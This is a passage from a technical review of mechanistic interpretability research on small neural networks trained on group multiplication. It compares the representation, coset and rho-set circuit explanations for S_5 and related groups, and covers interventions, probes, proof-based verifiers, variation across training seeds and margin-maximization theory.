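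The function f can be, for instance, the value that a neuron receives from its left input for each permutation. The researchers computed C_H for all the subgroups of S_5, of which there are 156, and assigned each neuron to the subgroup with the lowest value. (The subgroup that contains only the identity has to be left out, since a coset with one element has no variance.)

C_H is 0 if f is constant on every coset, as it is for the neuron in the example. The formula adds up the variances instead of averaging them, so the maximum of C_H is the number of cosets. Random weights come close to that maximum, scoring about 4.8 for the five cosets of H_1. Stander and colleagues take a value below 1 to mean that the cosets help to explain f. This is a demanding standard for H_1, because its cosets then explain more than 80% of the variance.

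They trained 128 networks on S_5, with hidden layers of 128 to 4,096 neurons, as well as networks on S_6. They report that the great majority of neurons concentrate heavily on the cosets of some subgroup. But this claim covers every kind of subgroup, so a neuron can also score well if its values nearly agree within each pair that forms a coset of a two-element subgroup. Such pairs would not support the circuit described above.

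The output weights give stricter evidence. Among neurons assigned to the same coset, the correlation between output weights was close to 100%, except in rare cases where a neuron signalled membership instead of ruling it out. The correlation was only 0 to 50% between neurons for different cosets with related irreps. These networks used a small number of fixed patterns of output weights, as the coset circuit requires, whereas a network that reads out a 4 × 4 matrix could spread its output weights over any combination of the sixteen entries.

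### Removing neurons

If the coset neurons perform the computation, the network should work with only those neurons and fail without them. To test this, Stander and colleagues selected neurons by how strongly they concentrate on a single irrep. When they kept only the neurons above 90%, accuracy stayed perfect in 24 runs on S_6 and averaged 98.2% in 107 runs on S_5. When they removed those neurons instead, accuracy fell to 4% on S_6 and 8% on S_5. They take this as evidence that the coset circuit is necessary and sufficient. But neurons that multiply matrices would also concentrate on one irrep, so the selection does not favour either account. The ablations confirm that single-irrep neurons matter, which Chughtai and colleagues had already found.

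### Interventions on the trained networks

Stander and colleagues accept that the patterns in the weights and logits fit both circuits. They base their confidence in the coset circuit on interventions, in which they changed part of the network and compared the effect with the circuit's prediction. They averaged the results over 128 S_5 networks of different sizes.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
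|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
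| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The swap shows that the left and right embeddings are not interchangeable. In the coset circuit, the left embedding holds right cosets and the right embedding holds left cosets, so swapping them should make the network's answers wrong. After the swap, the loss is close to 4.79, the loss for uniform guessing. If the swapped networks had cleanly computed ba, they would still have been right on the 840 pairs that commute, or 5.8% of all pairs. However, a representation circuit would probably fail this test too, because the two embeddings start from different random weights and train separately, so even two copies of the same matrices need not use the same coordinates.

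The sign reversals show that the answer depends on the relation between the two inputs, not on the sign of either one alone. In the coset circuit, reversing one sign turns the subtraction into an addition. The neurons for the right answer's cosets then become active and push its logit down, which fits the accuracy of 0%, below the 0.8% expected from guessing. Reversing both signs restores the cancellation. But matrix multiplication would produce the same results. The product of −ρ(a) and ρ(b) is −ρ(ab), which gives the right answer the lowest score, and when both signs are reversed, the minus signs cancel.

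Stander and colleagues emphasize that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss. In their circuit, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative sum, so it misses products that lie outside the coset. The absolute value avoids this, since |v − v′| is zero only when v and v′ match. The lower loss shows that the network does not need ReLU's distinction between positive and negative sums. They call this a very strange property that the representation circuit does not predict.

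The size of the fall has a simpler explanation, though. For a neuron with input z, |z| equals 2·ReLU(z) − z, and reversing both signs gives ReLU(−z), which equals ReLU(z) − z. Since the reversal left the loss unchanged, the −z terms probably cancel across neurons. The absolute value would then double all the logits. When a network already gives the correct answer a probability near 1, the loss is roughly n·e^(−gap), where n is the number of closest wrong answers and the gap is the difference between the correct logit and theirs. Doubling the gap therefore turns a loss of L into L²/n. If the closest wrong answers are the ten permutations one swap away from the correct one, this gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The match with the measured 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ is partly luck, because the published losses are averages over many networks, but any circuit whose −z terms cancel would show a similar fall. The squaring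 neurons of He and colleagues, which multiply matrices, also give the same output for z and −z.

The noise tests concern the neurons' threshold at zero. Noise with mean 1 activates neurons that should be inactive, and it reduces accuracy much more than noise with mean −1, which leaves them inactive. This is consistent with a circuit in which an inactive neuron indicates the correct coset.

The paper also describes a test that replaces the activity of active neurons with random values around each neuron's mean. This could show whether the neurons act as switches or encode matrix entries, because the network should keep working only if they act as switches. However, the results section doesn't list this test by name.

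The interventions therefore rule out several cruder mechanisms but do not clearly distinguish between the two main ones. The case for the coset explanation depends more on the near-constant values within cosets and the clustered output weights.

### Objections to the representation circuit

The main objection of Stander and colleagues is that Chughtai and colleagues never gave a precise mechanism by which one layer of ReLU neurons multiplies two matrices. Without one, nobody could derive detailed predictions and test them. Stander and colleagues looked for such a mechanism and failed to find it. Two steps of the proposed circuit did not replicate:

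- They found no evidence that the embeddings or the output layer store the matrices of any irrep except the sign.
- They found no evidence that the neurons multiply these matrices, again except for the sign.

The coset explanation also gives another reason why the logits resemble characters. In the idealised readout above, the score of a candidate c depends on how many cosets contain both ab and c, which is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The standard character of abc⁻¹ is that number minus 1. Counting cosets therefore gives the same ranking of candidates, and the same gaps between their scores, as the trace of a matrix product. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between such counts and irreps.

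The overlap extends to the neurons. The 25 answers are the entries of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of ab, and the standard irrep is derived from that matrix. A layer that contains all 25 answers therefore contains the sixteen entries of ρ(ab), up to a change of basis. Chughtai and colleagues could recover ρ(ab) from the neurons even if no neuron had helped multiply matrices.

A further objection is that irreps and subgroups do not match one to one, so a list of irreps does not identify the circuits. The appendix supports this with counts for the symmetric groups, but its columns are mislabelled. The 30 subgroups and 11 irreps listed for S_5 are actually the 30 subgroups of S_4 and their 11 conjugacy classes. S_5 has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, so the mismatch is larger than the appendix shows.

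For S_5, however, another table in the same appendix weakens the objection. It lists the irreps needed to describe membership in each kind of subgroup. Only three kinds need just one nontrivial irrep: the subgroups that fix one object need the standard irrep, F_20 needs one of the five-dimensional irreps, and A_5 needs the sign irrep. The main S_5 network of Chughtai and colleagues used the standard and sign irreps, so its circuits match two kinds of subgroup exactly. None of the other three nontrivial irreps of S_5 describes membership in a subgroup by itself, so neurons that use them need a more complicated explanation.

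The published abstract describes the networks as completely reverse-engineered, but the body of the paper makes the weaker claim that they form many different circuits and that cosets describe the vast majority. Wu and colleagues later drew on both the coset explanation and the earlier one to develop a third, the rho-set circuit.

What transfers from modular addition depends on which account is correct. The representation circuit extends the Fourier circuit directly, but the coset circuit matches what networks do on C_113 only if it is described more loosely, for example with the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues.

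### Probing for subgroups, commutativity and the identity

Analyzing neurons by hand is slow. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and networks without attention on cyclic, dihedral and symmetric groups, and tried to recover group-theoretic concepts from them without working out the circuit.

They looked for subgroups using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of one layer. Each probe had to distinguish pairs in which both inputs belong to a subgroup H from all other pairs. For comparison, they trained probes on random sets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on real subgroups, particularly in later layers. This was true of A_5 in a transformer trained on S_5 and of the rotations in networks without attention trained on D_30.

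The results varied widely between runs. Some networks performed the group operation accurately even though the probes did little better than guessing. In transformers trained on S_5, the probes failed to detect A_5 if the network converged within 20 to 50 passes through the data, but detected it if convergence took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the cleaner solutions reached by grokking contain more algebraic structure.

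These probes support the coset circuit only weakly. They test for information about the inputs, whereas the circuit depends on the coset of the product. The subgroups that the paper names for the probes are also all normal, like A_5, so they exclude non-normal subgroups such as H_1. A single sign neuron that is active only when both inputs are even would be enough for the A_5 probe to succeed, and both accounts include such neurons. A network can also solve S_5 without the sign irrep, which would explain why some runs showed no trace of A_5.

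Kvinge and colleagues tested for commutativity by measuring how often a network gives the same answer, right or wrong, to (a, b) and (b, a). In transformers trained on C_100, this agreement rose earlier in training than agreement between arbitrary pairs with equal sums. The internal activity for (a, b) and (b, a) was also more similar. When they removed every pair containing a certain element from training, the two orders still agreed more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, though the agreement did not recover after its early drop. They conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one. The effect may come partly from the architecture, because these transformers use one embedding for both inputs.

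They found no sign that the networks treat the identity element e as special. Accuracy on pairs containing e rose together with overall accuracy, so the networks did not learn that combining g with e gives g before they learned the rest. A special rule for e would save little, since only 239 of the 14,400 pairs in S_5 contain e.

In a second test, the networks also failed to output g when given e and an element g that they had never seen in training. This failure is much less informative because, with one-hot inputs, an unseen symbol has an untrained embedding, and nothing connects it to the output for the same element. The networks would have failed even if they had learned the rule for every other element.

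## Deciding between explanations that fit the same evidence

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S_5 multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded that networks of the same design check cosets. Both teams relied heavily on showing that logits and weights correlated well with a formula. On S_5 this method can't distinguish the two explanations, because their formulas give the same logits up to a constant.

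### One set of logits, two formulas

A permutation of five objects corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends j to i, and zeros elsewhere. Each object that stays in place puts a 1 on the diagonal, so the trace is the number of fixed points. The standard irrep leaves out the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which contributes 1 to the trace, so its character is the number of fixed points minus 1.

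In the representation circuit, the score of a candidate c is the character of abc⁻¹. This permutation undoes c and then applies ab, so it has one fixed point for every object that ab and c send to the same place. Each such object also corresponds to a coset that contains both ab and c.

Suppose ab sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 and leaves 4 and 5 in place, while c swaps 1 and 2. Both send 1 to 2, 4 to 4 and 5 to 5, so they share three cosets. Undoing c and then applying ab swaps 1 and 3 and leaves 2, 4 and 5 in place. The result has three fixed points and a character of 2. For any ab, the 120 candidates divide as follows.

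| Number of candidates | Cosets shared with ab | Standard character of abc⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right answer) | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 44 | 0 | −1 |

Only the differences between logits affect the network's probabilities, so subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change them. If a network counted shared cosets, its logits would correlate perfectly with the standard character without the network multiplying any matrices.

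The same thing happens with the subgroup F_20. Its cosets involve only one irrep besides the trivial one, so the number of shared cosets is the character of a five-dimensional irrep plus 1. Ablating the logits doesn't separate the explanations either, because deleting the standard character also deletes the coset count. To beat its rival, an explanation has to predict the weights of individual neurons and how their contributions add up.

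### The rho-set circuit

Wu and colleagues looked for such an explanation, starting from Chughtai and colleagues' finding that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single irrep. For the standard irrep of S_5, that leaves sixteen free numbers for each of a neuron's three sets of weights (first input, second input and output). They fitted these numbers, arranged them in 4 × 4 matrices, and found that each matrix was close to the product of a column vector and a row vector. The vectors from different neurons formed a few tight clusters.

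The cluster centres formed a rho-set, the paper's term for a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. For the standard irrep, removing the component along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) from the five coordinate unit vectors gives five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrix ρ(g) moves the vector for object j to the vector for object g(j). The rho-sets from networks trained on S_4 and A_5 are easier to picture because they lie in three dimensions. They form the corners of a tetrahedron and an icosahedron, respectively.

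A complete rho-set circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors u and v from the set, including the pairs with u = v. All these neurons share one further vector, q. Up to scale, the weights are:

- for the first input a, u·ρ(a)q
- for the second input b, −q·ρ(b)v
- for candidate answer c, −u·ρ(c)v

Adding up the neurons gives the logit

L(c) = −Σ u·ρ(c)v · ReLU( u·ρ(a)q − q·ρ(b)v ), summed over all u and v in the rho-set

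Trained networks often have several neurons for the same pair of vectors, but the combined strength of those neurons is about equal for every pair. Each neuron has the form that He and colleagues later derived for squaring neurons on arbitrary groups, with u as their p and −v as their r. The rho-set circuit is more restricted than this form because u and v come from a finite set and q is the same for every neuron.

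The formula simplifies because ρ(a) and ρ(b) only shuffle the rho-set. Replacing u with ρ(a)u and v with ρ(b⁻¹)v therefore puts the terms in a different order without changing their sum:

L(c) = −Σ u·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU( q·(u − v) )

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. It means the network handles all pairs of inputs in essentially the same way.

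The formula also suggests why the right answer scores highest. When c = ab, the factor in front of the ReLU is u·v, which is largest when u = v. But then u − v is zero, so the ReLU removes the terms that would have lowered the right answer's score most. For the standard irrep and some others, Wu and colleagues prove that no candidate can score higher than ab, whatever q is.

### The circuit as arithmetic with five numbers

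For the standard irrep of S_5, the circuit needs only five values, the products of q with the five vectors. Suppose these are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for objects 1 to 5. The neuron for places i and j takes the value for the object that a sends to i and subtracts the value for the object that b sends j to. With i = 1 and j = 5, this is the coset neuron for the shared coset "sends 5 to 1".

Each unit of activity in this neuron lowers the logits of the candidates that send j to i by 0.8 and raises the others by 0.2. The right answer scores 4. If the five objects sit on a line at positions 1 to 5, the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves some of them, and a wrong candidate c loses one point for every unit that an object moves to the right. The candidate therefore scores 3 if the permutation swaps objects 1 and 2, and 0 if it swaps objects 1 and 5.

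The standard character gives both of these candidates a score of 2, so even a perfect rho-set circuit doesn't reproduce the character. With these five numbers, the formula implies that the character explains 53% of the variance in the logits, although the circuit is right on every pair. Chughtai and colleagues measured 39% to 85% in their S_5 networks and attributed the rest to by-products of the ReLU. Much of that unexplained variance may instead come from the algorithm itself.

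The formula may also explain why Stander and colleagues found no irrep matrices in the embeddings except the sign. The neurons in this circuit use only the vector ρ(a)q, which has four numbers, rather than the full matrix ρ(a), which has sixteen.

### What each earlier account had right

Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron uses a single irrep, since all the weights in a rho-set circuit are combinations of one irrep's matrix entries. But they assumed that the ReLU step multiplied matrices without explaining how, and they could not explain why their networks learned some irreps of S_5 much more often than others of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of each irrep's smallest rho-set, because a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

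| Irrep of S_5 | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest rho-set | Pairs, and so neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

(Their own table gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep. But it also says that a subgroup of order 12 keeps each vector in place, which makes 120/12 = 10 vectors.)

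Networks reportedly learn irreps with smaller rho-sets more often. The comparison covers only a few irreps, but the result is consistent with the networks' limited size. Chughtai and colleagues' S_5 networks had 128 neurons, enough for a complete circuit with the standard irrep but far too few for the six-dimensional one.

Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets. The first input affects a neuron only through the vector that ρ(a) moves to u, and the elements that move a given vector to u form a coset. For the five vectors of the standard irrep, these are the cosets of the subgroups that fix one object. The subgroups for different vectors in the same rho-set are conjugate, which explains why the two inputs of a neuron use conjugate subgroups.

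The coset account leaves more of the circuit unexplained. It requires a neuron's two input values to cancel when the product lies in the shared coset, but many sets of values do that. Some also nearly cancel for other products, which would cause the network to make mistakes. The account describes the output weights only as lower inside the coset than outside, and it omits the output bias. It also doesn't explain why each neuron concentrates on a single irrep. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreps, and Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the concentration they observed.

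The two accounts are compatible. Wu and colleagues prove that any function that is constant on cosets and built from a single irrep must have the rho-set form. The rho-set description therefore adds nothing to the two earlier findings combined when applied to one set of weights in one neuron. Its new claims are about how a neuron's input and output weights relate to each other and how the neurons divide up the pairs of vectors.

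For the standard irrep, this favours Stander and colleagues' account of what the neurons do, because the neurons compare positions, as in the coset circuit. Irreps explain the particular values in the comparison.

### Explanations as compact proofs

Wu and colleagues checked how much the interventions of Stander and colleagues can show by repeating them on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that a coset circuit could use.

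| Intervention on the modulo-53 networks | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.071 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.9% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 99.7% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.9% | 0.0045 |

The effects and the noise test results are similar to those on S_5. Here they can't depend on exact cosets, so similar results on S_5 are weak evidence for a circuit made of cosets. Someone defending the coset explanation could appeal to the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues, but would then have to accept that the interventions don't test for subgroups.

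Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, based on a method that their co-author Jason Gross had helped develop on a different task. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. The researchers therefore turned an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and a description of its supposed mechanism and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the description is wrong. A record of the program's steps is a formal proof of the bound, and a faster program gives a more compact proof.

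The simplest verifier needs no explanation. It runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of S_5 and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy. For a group of order n and a network with m neurons, the work grows as m·n³, because there are n² pairs and each requires n logits from m neurons. The work of the rho-set verifier grows only as m·n². It proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the rho-set formula exactly, using the irrep and vectors that the description gives for each neuron.
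2. It computes the margin of the idealised network, the difference between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. By bi-equivariance this margin is the same for every pair, so one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it computes an upper limit on how far the real network's margin can fall short of the ideal one. It gets this limit from the overall size of the differences between the real and ideal weights, without computing all 120 logits.
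4. It counts the pairs for which the ideal margin exceeds the limit. The share of such pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the ideal margin is 10 and the actual margin falls short of it by at most 7, the right answer still leads by at least 3.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S_5, each with 128 neurons. The rho-set verifier took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

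These times don't include the search for the description. Clustering the vectors was the most fragile step of the search, so the researchers ran the process several times for each network and kept the description with the highest bound. Choosing the best run doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a wrong description can't push the bound above the true accuracy. But verifying the networks was fast only after most of the work of interpreting them was done.

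The mean bound was 50.4%, but few networks were near it. About half had bounds close to 100%, and most of the others had a bound of 0%, although their true accuracy was also about 100%. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks departed from the formula in one of two ways:

- **The vector q differed between neurons.** The terms then no longer combine into the simplified formula, so step 2 is invalid. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.
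- **Neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing.** Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as networks trained on modular addition can approximate an integral over phases.

The other 55 networks had a mean bound of 91.7%. Replacing all their weights with idealised versions also lowered the loss every time, as expected if the differences between the actual and idealised weights are mostly noise.

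The verifier for the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. It averaged the weights over cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible error was much larger. The coset account doesn't cover the bias, but the bound was still 0% for networks trained without one.

Wu and colleagues point out that a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because their verifier may have been too pessimistic. They report no useful bound from either earlier explanation, but they describe a separate verifier only for the coset explanation. The representation explanation doesn't specify what each neuron does, so it provides no idealised network to compare the real one with.

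For the networks with high bounds, the proof is stronger evidence than a correlation because it covers every input pair and limits the total effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. But it does not show that the circuit must be described in terms of irreps, because a coset circuit with specific values filled in fits the same weights and would also pass the test.

The explanation covers fewer networks on A_5. Of 100 networks trained on that group, 78 departed from the formula, mostly because pairs were missing, even though Wu and colleagues had doubled the number of neurons to 256. On S_4, 48 departed from it. The findings about individual neurons held for every finite group they examined, so the explanation is incomplete in how the neurons work together.

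### Two groups with the same characters

Another way to avoid the ambiguity of characters is to compare two groups that share them. A researcher with a background in pure mathematics did this in 2026 and posted the results on an internet forum. The work was the researcher's first project in mechanistic interpretability and has not been peer reviewed, so the results need independent confirmation.

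Both groups have 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the symmetries of a regular 52-sided polygon, and doing any reflection twice gives the identity. The dicyclic group also contains a cycle of 52 elements, but combining any of its other 52 elements with itself gives the element halfway around that cycle. Both groups have four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps, and their character tables are identical.

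The dihedral and dicyclic groups differ in two ways that their character tables do not show. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two, while the dicyclic group has only one. All the dihedral irreps can use real matrices, but 13 of the dicyclic irreps are quaternionic, so their 2 × 2 matrices need complex numbers even though their characters are real.

The author trained one-layer transformers on 40% of each table for up to 80,000 passes, first with 38 random seeds per group and later with 138. The weight comparisons used only the seeds for which the models generalised on both groups.

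| Measurement | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Runs that never got beyond memorising | 0 | 17 |
| Median passes before generalising | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap, 27 matched seeds | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap, 105 matched seeds | 0.063 | 0.038 |

The clearest difference is that the dicyclic group takes about twice as long to learn. In networks without attention it took nearly three times as long, though every run eventually generalised. Both circuits describe the trained network, so neither predicts how long training takes.

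The extra time may come from the quaternionic irreps. In 94 of 105 dicyclic runs, these irreps became prominent in the embedding no earlier than the real ones, and usually much later. In preliminary work on other groups, Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's weight matrices have rank four for quaternionic irreps and rank one for real ones, so a network may have more to learn. Network width may also matter, because in a few runs with networks four times as wide, those trained on the dicyclic group generalised about as fast as those trained on the dihedral group.

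The author trained linear probes to identify the coset of the product ab from the network's activations, for all seven normal subgroups other than the trivial one and the whole group. The probes often reached 100% accuracy. As a control, the author measured how well the same cosets could be identified from only the irreps the network used. On average, the probes did no better than this control for either group. The author concludes that cosets add nothing beyond the irreps.

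This result is weak evidence for or against the coset circuit. The probes tested only normal subgroups, whereas the main circuits of Stander and colleagues use subgroups that are not normal. In the dihedral group, the probes left out the 52 subgroups that consist of the identity and one reflection, which make up most of the difference in subgroups between the two groups. Even probes for the subgroups the circuit uses might not distinguish between the explanations, because on S_5, membership in the cosets of a subgroup that fixes one object depends only on the trivial and standard irreps. A network that ran the coset circuit perfectly would therefore also show no coset information beyond its irreps.

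The matrix-versus-trace gap is the share of the variance in the logits that full irrep matrices explain beyond their characters (their traces). As a check, the author measured the gap on addition modulo 113, where the matrices contain nothing beyond their traces, and found that it was exactly zero.

With 27 matched seeds, the gap did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.25), and the author described this as a real null result rather than a lack of data. With 105 seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0019). The estimated difference was about 0.02 both times, so the first test probably had too few seeds to detect it.

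The author checked the comparison several times as runs accumulated, which makes a chance finding more likely than the p-value implies. In networks without attention, though, the gap was again larger for the dihedral group, with p = 0.0005 over 31 seeds. The author had predicted the opposite direction and has no explanation for the result. The gap suggests that the networks treat the two kinds of irrep differently, but it doesn't measure whether the networks multiply matrices.

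A causal test was impossible in these transformers. The test was to remove the irrep structure that coset membership cannot express and see whether the network failed. But the directions that separate the cosets filled all 64 dimensions of the network's internal activity, so there was nothing else to remove. In a network with 256 dimensions they fill only 96, so the test would be possible there.

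## How the circuit varies when the operation stays the same

Two networks trained on the same operation from different random starting weights do not learn identical circuits. In a transfer test, a difference between the circuits for two operations therefore means little unless it is larger than the usual difference between two runs on one of those operations.

In the seven-group comparison by Chughtai and colleagues, the share of logit variance that characters explained covers overlapping ranges on S_5 and A_5, so a researcher with one network per group could have found the better fit on either group. The ranges on C_118 and D_59 are far apart, so those groups clearly differ. Even networks that use the same irreps can differ widely. Two S_5 networks without attention both learned only the sign and standard irreps, but the characters explained 84.8% of the variance in one and 59.3% in the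 other.

Training time varies too. Jeong and colleagues trained twenty S_5 networks with different random seeds, which took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Because training time can vary nearly sixfold between seeds, single runs can't establish a twofold difference between operations, such as the one reported for the dihedral and dicyclic groups.

### Fifty networks on S_5

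Chughtai and colleagues trained their attention-free network 50 times on S_5 and recorded which irreps contributed to the logits. The sign and standard irreps were the most common. The standard irrep multiplied by the sign and the two five-dimensional irreps were less common, and all three appeared about equally often. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep. Most networks used two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some used more.

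These counts depend on a low threshold. An irrep counted as learned if its logit similarity exceeded 0.005. An irrep at that threshold explains only 0.0025% of the variance in the logits, so some of the extra irreps may contribute very little.

Networks trained on S_5 learned five-dimensional irreps fairly often, and they learned the standard four-dimensional irrep clearly more often than its sign-multiplied version. The researchers had expected neither result. They had predicted that networks would prefer irreps of lower dimension, which they considered simpler. Since the smallest faithful irreps of S_5 have four dimensions, they expected networks to learn nothing larger and to choose arbitrarily between the two four-dimensional ones.

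The second failure is more surprising because the less popular irrep better separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign lowers the scores of the ten closest wrong answers from 2 to −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers then score 1, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3, while the dimension stays the same. Wu and colleagues attribute the preference for the standard irrep to its complete rho-set circuit needing far fewer neurons.

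Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but the order after that was less regular. In the main S_5 network, the sign irrep appeared around pass 250 and the standard irrep only around pass 50,000. Networks with too few neurons to generalise reliably learned the sign irrep as well, and some narrow networks that did generalise replaced it with a larger irrep late in training. After the sign irrep, dimension only roughly predicted the order. One A_5 network, for example, learned a five-dimensional irrep before any three-dimensional one. In one S_5 run, the test loss fell in two steps because the network learned a five-dimensional irrep in addition to the standard one around pass 100,000.

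### Transformers learn fewer irreps

Chughtai and colleagues also list the irreps each network learned in their experiments on seven groups, with four seeds per architecture. The table gives the lowest and highest number of irreps learned by a network for each group, excluding the trivial irrep.

| Group | Irreps available | Learned without attention | Learned by transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
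| C_118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D_59 | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D_61 | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S_5 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S_6 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A_5 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

The transformers used fewer irreps although they had more parameters. (The D_61 transformer with nine irreps had not fully solved the task.) For cyclic groups the difference is smaller than it looks in the table, because many of the listed frequencies are doubles of others and may be by-products of the ReLU. But every C_118 network without attention still has six or seven frequencies when the doubles are left out.

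The cause is unclear because the two architectures differ in several ways. The transformers have attention, a shared embedding for both inputs and four times as many neurons. Width alone is an unlikely explanation, because varying the number of neurons from 32 to 256 in networks without attention had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned.

The architecture may also affect which irreps a network learns. On S_5, two of the four transformers learned the standard irrep and two learned its sign-multiplied version. The 50 networks without attention learned the standard irrep most often and the sign-multiplied version much less often, but four transformers are too few to establish that the architectures differ in how often they learn each one.

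### Weak universality and differences in name only

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. All the networks learned features and circuits from the same family, which has one member for each irrep, but they differed in which members they learned, how many, and in what order. In their main S_5 network, the researchers found only two of the six possible members. They compared the family to a periodic table and recommended checking an explanation on many networks before treating it as general.

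On cyclic groups, some of this variation is unavoidable. Multiplying every symbol of C_113 by 3 preserves sums, because a + b = c implies 3a + 3b = 3c. This renaming turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency 3k. A network with one-hot inputs, random starting weights and random training pairs is therefore equally likely to learn frequency k or 3k. The same holds for any other nonzero multiplier, so all 56 frequencies are equally likely. Networks could consistently learn the same set of frequencies only if they each learned all 56. The four C_113 transformers learned thirteen different frequencies in total, and only frequency 56 occurred in more than one network.

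S_5 has no renaming of its elements that preserves products and exchanges two of its irreps, so the preference for the standard irrep is real. The S_6 results show that a small sample can make a preference look stronger than it is. All four transformers trained on S_6 learned the same five-dimensional irrep, but their agreement was partly luck. S_6 is the only symmetric group with a product-preserving renaming that exchanges this irrep with another, which is either the standard irrep or its sign-multiplied version. Networks must therefore learn both irreps in the pair equally often on average, yet none of the four learned the other one.

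A fair measure of variation should ignore differences that a renaming can remove. On S_5, this leaves the choice between irreps that differ by more than a renaming, and three theoretical papers try to predict that choice.

### The solution with the largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) looks for the best solution a network could reach, rather than following its training. A network's margin on one pair of inputs is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and its margin on the whole table is the smallest of these. Larger weights increase the margin trivially, so networks have to be compared at the same total weight size. An earlier theorem links this to training by showing that, as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest possible margin.

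The theory covers networks with one layer of squaring neurons and no biases, trained on the complete table. It measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the results. A squaring neuron's effect on the logits also grows with the cube of that length, so one strong neuron adds as much to this sum as several weaker ones with the same total effect.

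For modular addition, one neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the weights for a, for b and for the answer. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls from 1 to 1/√2, about 0.71, and each product falls to about 0.35. The two products add up to about 0.71, compared with 1 for a neuron that uses a single frequency. Using a single frequency therefore gives the largest margin for weights of the same overall size.

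The theorem for general groups extends this to irreps. In a network with the largest margin, each neuron uses exactly one irrep, and every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron. The network uses every non-trivial irrep because it gives all wrong answers the same logit, and a function that is high on one element and equal on all others contains every irrep.

This requires the group's irreps to be real, and it requires enough neurons, at least twice the sum of the cubed dimensions of the non-trivial irreps. For S_5 that is

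2 × (1 + 4³ + 4³ + 5³ + 5³ + 6³) = 1,190

For every kind of element except the identity, the sum of d^1.5 times the character over all non-trivial irreps must also be negative. S_5 narrowly meets this condition, with a sum of about −0.3 for the permutations that move all five objects in one cycle. When a group does not meet the condition, each neuron of the best network still uses only one irrep, but the network may not use every irrep.

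Morwani and colleagues also trained squaring networks on S_5 with the penalty the theory assumes. The margin approached the predicted maximum, nearly every neuron concentrated on a single irrep, and larger irreps had more neurons. In a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength at one frequency. The prediction about single neurons therefore seems to hold under some changes to the assumptions.

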